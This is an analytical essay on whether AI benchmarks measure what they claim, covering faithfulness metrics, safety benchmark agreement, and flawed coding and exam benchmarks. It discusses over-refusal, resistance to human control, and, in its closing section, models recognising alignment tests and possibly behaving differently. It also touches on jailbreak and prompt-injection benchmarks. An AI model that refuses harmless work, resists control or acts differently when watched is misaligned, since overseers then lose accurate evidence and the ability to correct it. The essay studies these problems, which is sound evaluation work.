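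Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of faithfulness. According to *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the tool DeepEval treats an answer as faithful if it doesn't contradict the documents. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) used RAGAS, which calculates the share of claims that can be inferred from the documents. If an answer makes ten claims, and the documents support six and don't mention the other four, it would get full marks under the first definition and 60% under the second.

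The first definition also gives high scores to answers that had no documents to contradict. In the biomedical study, a system that received no documents scored 0.978 for faithfulness, while systems that received documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902. A team choosing by this score alone would therefore pick the system that received no documents.

The median of 0.21 isn't directly comparable with Zhu's average of 0.79. Neloy and Islam compared scores for single answers, while Zhu compared averages for whole models, which are less noisy, so the frameworks might agree more about which of several systems is best. Their disagreement also doesn't show which of them are wrong. To find that out, a team needs to compare their scores with human ratings. The 92.5% is partly a result of requiring agreement across all three groups, since five frameworks whose scores barely correlate will often prevent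 a consensus.

The single-answer result still matters for choosing a framework, because a team that uses a faithfulness score to block bad answers would block quite different answers depending on the framework.

### When a correlated metric is worth keeping

Sha and Zhao suggest that two benchmarks may be redundant if they correlate above 0.9, and that a new benchmark should correlate below 0.7 with every existing one. The 0.7 limit seems too strict. The average correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79, so most of those benchmarks would fail, even though a single average score missed some of the information in them.

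A fixed limit also doesn't account for noise, which sets a ceiling on correlations between tests as it does with human ratings. If each test has a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling is 0.8. A correlation of 0.76 would then mean that the tests measure almost the same thing, while the same figure for two very precise tests would allow for real differences in what they measure. Noise can also cause a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a new benchmark measures something new.

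Zhu proposes that benchmark developers run both tests. They would first check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor after adjusting for release date, and then whether several factors predict it better than one average does. A benchmark that fails both tests is probably repeating what the others measure. The second test only works if the table already contains related benchmarks. If a benchmark measures a completely new skill, nothing in the table would predict its results, so its developer would need evidence from elsewhere.

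A metric is still worth measuring if a decision depends on its actual value, even when it correlates strongly with another metric. Suppose knowledge exam scores correlate at −0.9 with the rate of unsafe advice, and that rate has a standard deviation of 5 points across chatbots. Predicting the unsafe rate from the exam leaves a typical error of 5 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 2.2 points. This is accurate enough to rule out the worst chatbots, but not to decide whether one stays below a limit of 2%.

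A test whose scores correlate with standard benchmarks can still reveal a weakness that a general capability score would miss. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor across ten standard benchmarks and 156 models. The researchers also gave ten models three tests adapted from human neuropsychology, and the scores correlated positively with the standard benchmarks. In one test, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes it has already ruled out. In one condition, GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.989 when it also received a text description. The researchers conclude that their tests measure distinct abilities, but ten models is a small sample for that claim. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.92.

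Correlations also describe only the models that researchers have tested. If developers start training chatbots for the knowledge exam, scores could rise even if the chatbots give just as much unsafe advice. A team that had replaced its own medical questions with the exam could then mistake the higher scores for safer advice to patients.

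## Whether safety benchmarks with the same label agree

A developer can raise some safety scores just by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how many safety benchmarks have this weakness. The title means presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

### Correlation with capability

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics and medicine. They used each model's score on the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance, as its capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that higher always meant safer. The table shows some of the results.

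| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, answer given in the text | Social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, answer not given | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
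| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

The benchmarks' names were a poor guide to which ones would do so. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In one version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks a person is relying on a stereotype or a guess. In the other, the text states the answer, so the question mostly tests reading. BBQ includes the second version as a control, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has reported scores on it as a safety result.

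The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, so it gives the first model an error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

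A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety. A chatbot that knows more medicine may recommend fewer dangerous doses. But its better score isn't evidence that the developer did anything specifically for safety. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability alone won't solve.

A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as the researchers acknowledge. With only 26 models, the true correlation may also be higher than the estimate. Discrim-Eval, a test of discrimination in decisions such as loan approvals, correlated with capability at 0.33, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.64. A strongly negative correlation can also mean that a benchmark measures capability. WMDP is a knowledge test that counts wrong answers as safe, so its correlation with capability is negative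 but about as strong as that of ETHICS.

### The multitrait-multimethod comparison

Researchers can use Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod comparison to check whether two tests of bias measure the same thing, which correlation with capability doesn't show. They measure several concepts, each by several methods, and compare the correlations.

Suppose the medical team tests chatbots for unsafe advice and for privacy leaks, each with multiple-choice questions and with conversations that an LLM judge grades. If the two privacy tests correlate at 0.7, while privacy and advice tests that use the same method correlate at only 0.3, the scores mostly reflect what the team wanted to measure. If the figures are reversed, a chatbot's privacy score depends more on the test method than on how the chatbot treats private information.

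Desai and colleagues adapted this idea to existing benchmarks, which rarely form such a neat grid. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias". They dropped four benchmarks on which the leading models hardly differed from the median model and another four on which scores depended on whether models followed the answer format, leaving 48.

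Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently. Within refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities.

Scores on tests of refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) had an average correlation of −0.42. This is a good sign, because researchers created over-refusal tests to catch models that score well on refusal tests by refusing too much.

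BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in absolute correlation averaged 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This may be partly because Desai and colleagues averaged the two versions of BBQ, so half of the score came from the version that Ren and colleagues had found to track capability. The result matters because OpenAI reported BBQ accuracy for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither reported any other bias benchmark for those models.

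The design of a test also had a large effect on bias scores. The average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. If a benchmark measures gender bias, its gender score should agree with gender scores from other benchmarks.

### Whether the judge explains the similarity

Desai and colleagues also tested whether the scoring method makes benchmarks correlate. They predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a label and whether they shared a scoring method (LLM judge or other). The coefficient was 0.526 for a shared scoring method and −0.058 for a shared label. They conclude that shared use of an LLM judge predicts similarity better than a shared concept does.

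This conclusion is less certain than the coefficients suggest. The analysis covered only benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. LLM judges scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so any two benchmarks scored by LLM judges were both refusal tests. Reasoning and comprehension tests had different labels but the same kind of scoring, and they correlate strongly because most capability tests do. These two facts alone could produce a large coefficient for scoring and none for the label.

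Only one benchmark, a multiple-choice refusal test from SG-Bench, separates the two explanations. Its model rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the other refusal tests, as a method effect would predict, but this is a single case. The researchers also repeated the analysis on four benchmarks with a different judge and got the same result, so a quirk of one judge model is an unlikely explanation. That check doesn't separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal.

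In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) split each of five benchmarks of harmful requests into its prompts and its scorer (the judge model, rubric and threshold). They collected one answer to every prompt from 13 open models, then applied all five scorers to the same answers, so that the effect of the questions can be separated from the effect of the scoring.

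The ForbiddenQuestions scorer labelled 97.4% of the answers to that benchmark's prompts unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer labelled about 12% of the same answers unsafe. The first counts almost any reply as unsafe, whereas the second requires specific harmful details.

Changing only the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing only the prompts (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points, compared with 9.9). But this was true of only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. They also didn't separate the effect of the judge model from that of its rubric, so a team can't tell which of the two matters more.

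Rankings were stable at the top and bottom but not in the middle. Across combinations of prompts and scorers, Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, while a model specialised in finance moved across nine positions.

The researchers then ran the multitrait-multimethod comparison on ten categories of harm. A category passes if different benchmarks' results for it agree more than a single benchmark's results for different categories do. The table shows six of the ten.

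| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four categories passed, but none by more than 0.03, which is too little to be meaningful with only 13 models. The high correlations may also be partly due to the choice of models. Three of the 13 were versions with their refusal training removed, and most tests would rank such models near the bottom, which inflates the correlations. The low correlations for privacy, hate and political campaigning are more informative, because those benchmarks disagreed even though the set included these easy comparisons.

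### Agent-safety benchmarks

Tests of AI agents that use tools disagree at least as much. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 such benchmarks and ran 12 models on four benchmarks. They measured agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four random ones. It was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no sign of agreement.

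Wang and colleagues compared three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe records of agents at work from unsafe ones, though Wang and colleagues showed that labelling them all "unsafe" earns a good F1. InjecAgent tests whether an agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for a user. The table shows how four of the models ranked, using the share of safe records recognised as the measure for R-Judge.

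| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18th | 17th | 1st |
| o3-mini | 1st | joint 6th | 4th |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6th | 1st | 13th |
| Mistral Large | 14th | 9th | joint 17th |

A developer who used AgentHarm alone would choose Llama 3.1 8B, which is last or nearly last on the other two benchmarks. Llama may do well on AgentHarm because the benchmark scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Low capability can't be the whole explanation, because Mixtral 8x22B did almost as badly as Llama on a science exam but tied for last on AgentHarm.

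R-Judge and AgentHarm initially correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which suggested that models better at recognising safe behaviour were more willing to do harm. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, about what chance would produce if the two tests were unrelated. The 95% interval for a correlation of −0.64 on seven models runs from about −0.94 to +0.22, so the initial result was weak evidence of a trade-off.

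Eighteen models is still a small sample, and leaving out one developer's models at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. Another correlation, between the share of R-Judge's safe records that a model recognised as safe and its score on the knowledge test MMLU, fell from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on twenty.

One pair of tests, AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, did agree. For the jailbreak test, Wang and colleagues gave the models 50 forbidden requests, each combined with three published jailbreak prompts. After they adjusted for scores on two knowledge exams, the two tests correlated at +0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled the data by developer, keeping each developer's models together. OpenAI models graded both tests, which could have inflated the agreement, but using a Gemini model to grade AgentHarm lowered the correlation only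 to 0.67.

Two models couldn't complete AgentHarm because of tool-use problems. If they had completed it and each scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would include zero. The agreement is also narrower than the word "safety" suggests, because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. After the same adjustment, neither R-Judge nor InjecAgent correlated significantly with the jailbreak test.

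### A general alignment factor

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, reached a very different conclusion. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, privacy protection and acceptance of human control. In many scenarios, a simulated user puts increasing pressure on the model over several messages. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation from 1 to 5.

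Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. A comparison with random data supported keeping a single factor. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment behaves as one construct, much like general intelligence in people.

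The designs of the studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Desai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Petrova and Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 53 | 18 in the main comparison | 24 |
| Tests | 48 benchmarks by many teams | 3 agent benchmarks by different teams | 37 behaviours in one benchmark |
| Scoring | Answer keys, word overlap and several LLM judges | The model's own verdicts, fixed rules and an LLM judge | One LLM judge with one scale |
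| Agreement on safety | Often weak | Near zero for R-Judge and AgentHarm | Average correlation of 0.54 |

The shared judge and format may have produced part of the general factor. If Claude Opus 4.5 gave models with a careful style slightly higher marks on everything, their scores on all 37 behaviours would rise together. Nobody has tested this directly. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results are consistent with it, since privacy rankings agreed much better with rankings for other harms on the same benchmark than with privacy rankings on other benchmarks. Different definitions of privacy could also explain that pattern.

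The judge's bias would have to be large to explain the whole average correlation of 0.54. If the behaviours were otherwise unrelated, style would need to account for about 54% of the variation between models on each behaviour. Petrova and Burden also found that the judge's scores on 50 conversations correlated at 0.84 with the average of five people's scores. On about 450 conversations, they correlated at 0.77 with GPT-5.2's scores and 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro's, and the judge showed almost no special preference for Claude models.

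These checks make a quirk of one judge a less likely explanation, but people and other LLMs can also give higher scores to the same style. The judge and the human raters gave similar overall scores but rarely agreed on which faults a conversation contained (an F1 of 0.11). If both scored a general impression, this pattern would be likely, but unclear criteria could also cause it.

Petrova and Burden did not repeat the factor analysis with the other judges' scores. The 450 conversations come to about 19 per model, too few to cover 37 behaviours. With more conversations, one judge could score half of the behaviours and another could score the rest. If behaviours correlated much less across the two halves than within them, part of the factor would come from the judge.

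Some other explanations don't involve the judge. Petrova and Burden point out that developers who invest in alignment probably train their models on many behaviours at once. The factor also correlated at 0.72 with an index of general capability, so capability could account for about half of its variance. Some of the 37 behaviours overlap. "Deception", "strategic deception" and "lying by omission" are separate entries, and near-duplicates increase the first component's share even if the remaining behaviours have little in common.

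Self-preservation was the only behaviour that didn't fit the general factor. Its loading was −0.113, which Petrova and Burden interpret as a possible tension with the rest of alignment, but with 24 models, a correlation that small is indistinguishable from zero. They also seem to have reversed its direction. They write that models high on the general factor show less self-preservation, but a high score on these scenarios means accepting human control, so a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models accept human control slightly less.

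### When weak agreement is acceptable

Low correlations between safety benchmarks don't necessarily mean that any of them is bad. Desai and colleagues compare safety to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up marks for five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. The signs don't have to correlate with one another for the total to be useful, and dropping heart rate because it didn't correlate with muscle tone would make the score worse. Safety may be similar, since a chatbot can refuse to help with fraud and still reveal a patient's address.

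If benchmarks with the same label disagree because they measure different properties, their disagreement is no reason to dismiss them, but one can't be used in place of another. For example, a good AgentHarm result is weak evidence of whether an agent will follow malicious instructions in an email. Broad labels also become harder to defend. If "bias" covers several unrelated properties, a developer who reports one bias benchmark has left most of them untested.

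An average of several benchmarks could still be useful, as the Apgar score is, if there were good reasons for including each benchmark and for its weight. There is too little evidence so far to say whether such averages can rank models reliably. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, 58.8% of the random variation in scores came from models doing better on some benchmarks than on others. The estimated reliability of a combined score had a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be anywhere from worthless to very good.

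Reading the answers can help show whether a disagreement comes from different definitions or poor measurement. Khan and Hadfield-Menell did this for the prompts on which their scorers disagreed most. Many of these prompts asked for explanations, such as how data breaches expose private information. Some scorers counted any substantive explanation as unsafe, while others counted only instructions that somebody could follow. Both are reasonable definitions of a privacy harm. A hospital whose chatbot explains privacy risks to patients would need the second definition, because the first would penalize those explanations.

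## Inspecting items and graders, and comparing scores with results in use

When two benchmarks disagree, correlations can't show which one contains mistakes. Somebody has to read the questions, the answer keys and the tests. In 2025 and 2026, experts did this for some of the best-known AI benchmarks and found serious faults in a large share of the items they read. Even a benchmark without mistakes can mislead if systems that score well on it don't do well in use, so researchers have also started comparing scores with results in use.

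### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a fault in open-source software and the code as it was before the repair, but not the tests its solution has to pass. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers inspect 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers for each task, and keeping 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second inspection. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the description did not specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation",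 which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One of these descriptions covers a single fault, while its tests cover three. The other 7 tasks had various problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3, a strong model, kept failing them. Such a selection is bound to include impossible tasks. For the whole benchmark, the audit shows only that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty. It also covered only tasks where scores might be too low. If a task's tests were so lenient that wrong repairs passed, o3 would probably have passed it nearly every time, and the engineers would never have seen it.

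If the 82 tasks really were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen the software's later history during training. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included a reference to the later version that introduced it. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task. All three reproduced parts of the original repairs or descriptions for some tasks. This shows that the benchmark had leaked into training data, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained as a result.

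OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still covers the benchmark but labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

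Models can pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, yet the best had reached 80.3%. Some faults make a task too easy. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that let incomplete repairs pass. But a model that passed all of those and every sound task would score only 75.3%, so the best model must also have passed some tasks that the engineers considered too strict, too vague or misleading. It may have guessed the missing details or seen the original repairs in training, or the engineers may have been too harsh.

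The audit can't settle this because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often engineers call a sound task broken and how many broken tasks the filter missed.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Peer-reviewed research directly conflicted with 29% of the official answers, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that, across the 321 questions, published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while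 the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

A conflict with a published paper doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since papers contain errors too. The exam's makers reported an error rate of 18% from their own check. That figure appears to come from a health-focused subset, where it rose to 25% when experts' disagreement was counted differently. None of these figures can be applied to the exam's many mathematics questions.

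The way the makers selected questions probably contributed to the errors. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that a question reached human reviewers only if several leading models failed it. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 passed this filter, or 19%. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models solve 85% of the sound ones. The filter removes about 81 of the 95 sound questions and none of the 5 faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match the wrong official one. About 19 questions remain, and a quarter of them are faulty. Human reviewers then had to find the faulty questions, but they spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

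Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, examined all 2,500 questions, which avoids the problem of a selective audit. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models attempted it eight times, and a team at the Chinese company Alibaba made the final decision. If a question was faulty but repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections. The results were:

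| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Corrected | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The uncertain group includes questions that the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to settle, and some corrections apparently concerned only the explanation that accompanies an answer, so the share of the exam that was wrong may be lower than 73%.

The change in scores gives a rough estimate of how many faults mattered. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up about a quarter of the exam (8.5 / 35 = 24%). This assumes that both versions include the same questions. The gain could also be partly circular, because models' answers were part of the evidence used to decide what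 to correct. Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to experts, but an expert who sees several models agree on an answer may be inclined to accept it.

The exam's makers have also released updated versions. The September 2026 edition of one, HLE-Rolling, corrects errors and replaces easy questions with harder ones. The corrections should raise scores and the harder questions should lower them, so comparing a model's scores on the old and new versions doesn't show how much the errors had reduced its original score. Artificial Analysis now uses another refined version, HLE-Diamond, in its index of model capability, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

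### Why a faulty answer key matters more for strong models

If 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong and a model never gets credit on those questions, its score is 0.95 times its true accuracy.

| True accuracy | Reported score | Answers marked wrong | Share of these caused by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 43% | 7% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 94.05% | 5.95% | 83% |

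Errors in the answer key account for few of the weakest model's apparent mistakes, but for five out of six of the strongest model's. They also make progress harder to see. If a developer halves a model's true error rate from 2% to 1%, the reported error rate falls only from 6.9% to 5.95%.

In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues encountered errors in the human solutions to *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, but several of those answers were first marked wrong because of the errors. If there were four such answers, the original score would have been 90% instead of 98%, and the model would have appeared to make five mistakes instead of one.

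Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it, so a fair audit also rechecks a random sample of the answers marked right. This matters most when the grader is lenient or the model may have memorised the official answers.

What a high score on Humanity's Last Exam means depends on how many of the official answers are wrong, which nobody knows precisely. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. If 18% of the official answers were wrong and the model got no credit on those questions, it would have answered about 90% of the remaining questions correctly. If only 5% were wrong, the figure would be 78%.

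### What benchmark papers report about validity

Checking every item takes a lot of work, so it helps to know how much evidence benchmark developers provide themselves. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers for keywords, which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445 and answered a list of questions about each.

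Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark measures the concept it is supposed to measure (construct validity). This count was fairly lenient, since it included papers whose developers merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Although 78.2% defined what they were measuring, nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness".

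These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.524. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published only on their own websites, and practice may have improved since 2024. A benchmark can be valid without a statistical test, but readers then have to work out for themselves whether a difference in scores could be due to chance.

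Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Most of the papers therefore offer little direct evidence of how well a high-scoring system performs in use.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested whether solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for the projects the tasks come from. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects and 95 of its 500 tasks.

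Without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, the maintainers reviewed 296 solutions from five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these repairs, so a rejection partly reflects the maintainer's taste or changing standards.

To allow for this, METR divided the rate at which maintainers accepted each model's solutions by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

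The adjustment may overstate the models' performance because it assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good solutions but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad solutions, the Rogan-Gladen correction would raise the 34% to 41% rather than 50%. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 repairs. Its 95% interval would run from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Even at 55%, the average gap would be more than 15 points, so the main result doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

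The interpretation of the gap depends on why the maintainers rejected the code. Some objected to its style, while others found that it broke something else or didn't fix the fault. A rejection contradicts the claim that a model can repair software if the fault remains, but not if the only problem is a poor variable name. METR also points out that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after feedback, so the study doesn't show that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may be different for current models.

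OpenAI's audit found many tests that reject correct solutions. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid solutions for only one task. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular failed solutions were acceptable. A solution can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. With only 27 tasks in METR's review, the share with wrongly rejected solutions could also be as high as 19%.

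Together, the studies show that SWE-bench Verified has errors in both directions. Some tests reject working repairs, and others pass code that a project's maintainers would refuse. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and using only one study to correct the score would make it less accurate if the error found in the other study is larger.

The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. This is weak evidence of a growing gap, because the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

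### Ratings of teaching and what pupils learn

A maintainer's decision is closer to real use than a test result, but it is still a judgement about the work, not a measure of its effects. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) compared LLM ratings with expert judgement and a later outcome. They had 16 models read transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools and rate seven aspects of teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. Trained experts had rated videos of the same lessons.

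The outcome was each teacher's value-added score, which estimates how much more the teacher's pupils improved on tests over a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict. Hardy and Kim used Kendall correlations to compare each model's ranking of the lessons with the experts' ranking and with the ranking by value-added score.

Models whose ratings agreed better with the experts' did not agree correspondingly better with pupils' learning, and in many cases their ratings correlated more negatively with it. The models' ratings also agreed more with one another than with the experts'. Combining the ratings didn't help. Hardy and Kim tried giving more weight to models that did well on a benchmark of teaching knowledge, and separately tried using only the ratings on which three models were unanimous. Both methods often made agreement with learning worse, as would be expected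 if the models' ratings reflect the same mistaken idea of good teaching.

The experts' ratings are a weak guide to learning too. In earlier research that averaged many ratings, they correlated with value-added scores at only 0.09 on one rating system and 0.18 on the other. Part of the models' failure therefore comes from the ratings they were asked to imitate, since even a model that reproduced those ratings perfectly would predict very little about learning.

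Such weak correlations are also hard to measure. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 780 independent observations, but the original dataset covers only about 350 teachers. Rating many lessons per teacher doesn't solve this, because all of a teacher's ratings share one value-added score for the year. Hardy and Kim describe the signal as faint but distinguishable from noise, and report that further checks supported their conclusions. The models also received only part of each lesson, as text, while the experts watched the video.

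Hardy and Kim used generalizability theory to find the sources of the models' errors. They could reliably attribute only 15% of the variation in error to the choice of model or prompt, so a school can't expect to solve the problem by switching to a generally better model. They also suggest that similar training data explains much of the misalignment, but this is less certain. The three largest components, which account for 57% of the variation, all involve interactions between particular models and particular transcripts, or leftover noise. Errors that depend on which model reads which transcript aren't obviously shared by all models. Hardy and Kim reply that models often err in the same direction even when the size of the error differs, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of training data.

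The medical team would face the same problem in checking whether its chatbot's safety score predicts what happens to patients. Serious harm is rare, it may appear weeks later, and patients differ in many ways besides the advice they receive. An intermediate outcome, such as whether patients with dangerous symptoms seek care in time, would be easier to measure. The team would still need to compare patients who used the chatbot with similar patients who didn't, ideally by assigning access at random.

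### When a model suspects that it is being tested

SWE-bench tests code that a model has already written. An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and its results have to predict how the model will behave elsewhere. They predict this less well if the model recognises the test and acts differently as a result. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test.

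Suppose a laboratory runs 500 scenarios and sees no harmful behaviour. If the scenarios represent real use, this is good evidence that the rate of harm is below about 0.6%. But if in 96% of them the model considered that it might be in a test, only the other 20 show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this. With no harmful behaviour in 20 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Running the same 500 scenarios ten times wouldn't solve the problem, because the same cues would probably prompt the same suspicion.

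Those 20 scenarios may not be typical either. A model is more likely to suspect a test when a situation is contrived or the stakes are unusually high, so the scenarios that raise no suspicion may also offer fewer temptations to misbehave, and comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion. A better experiment would randomly add or remove details that suggest a test within the same scenario and measure whether the model's behaviour changes.

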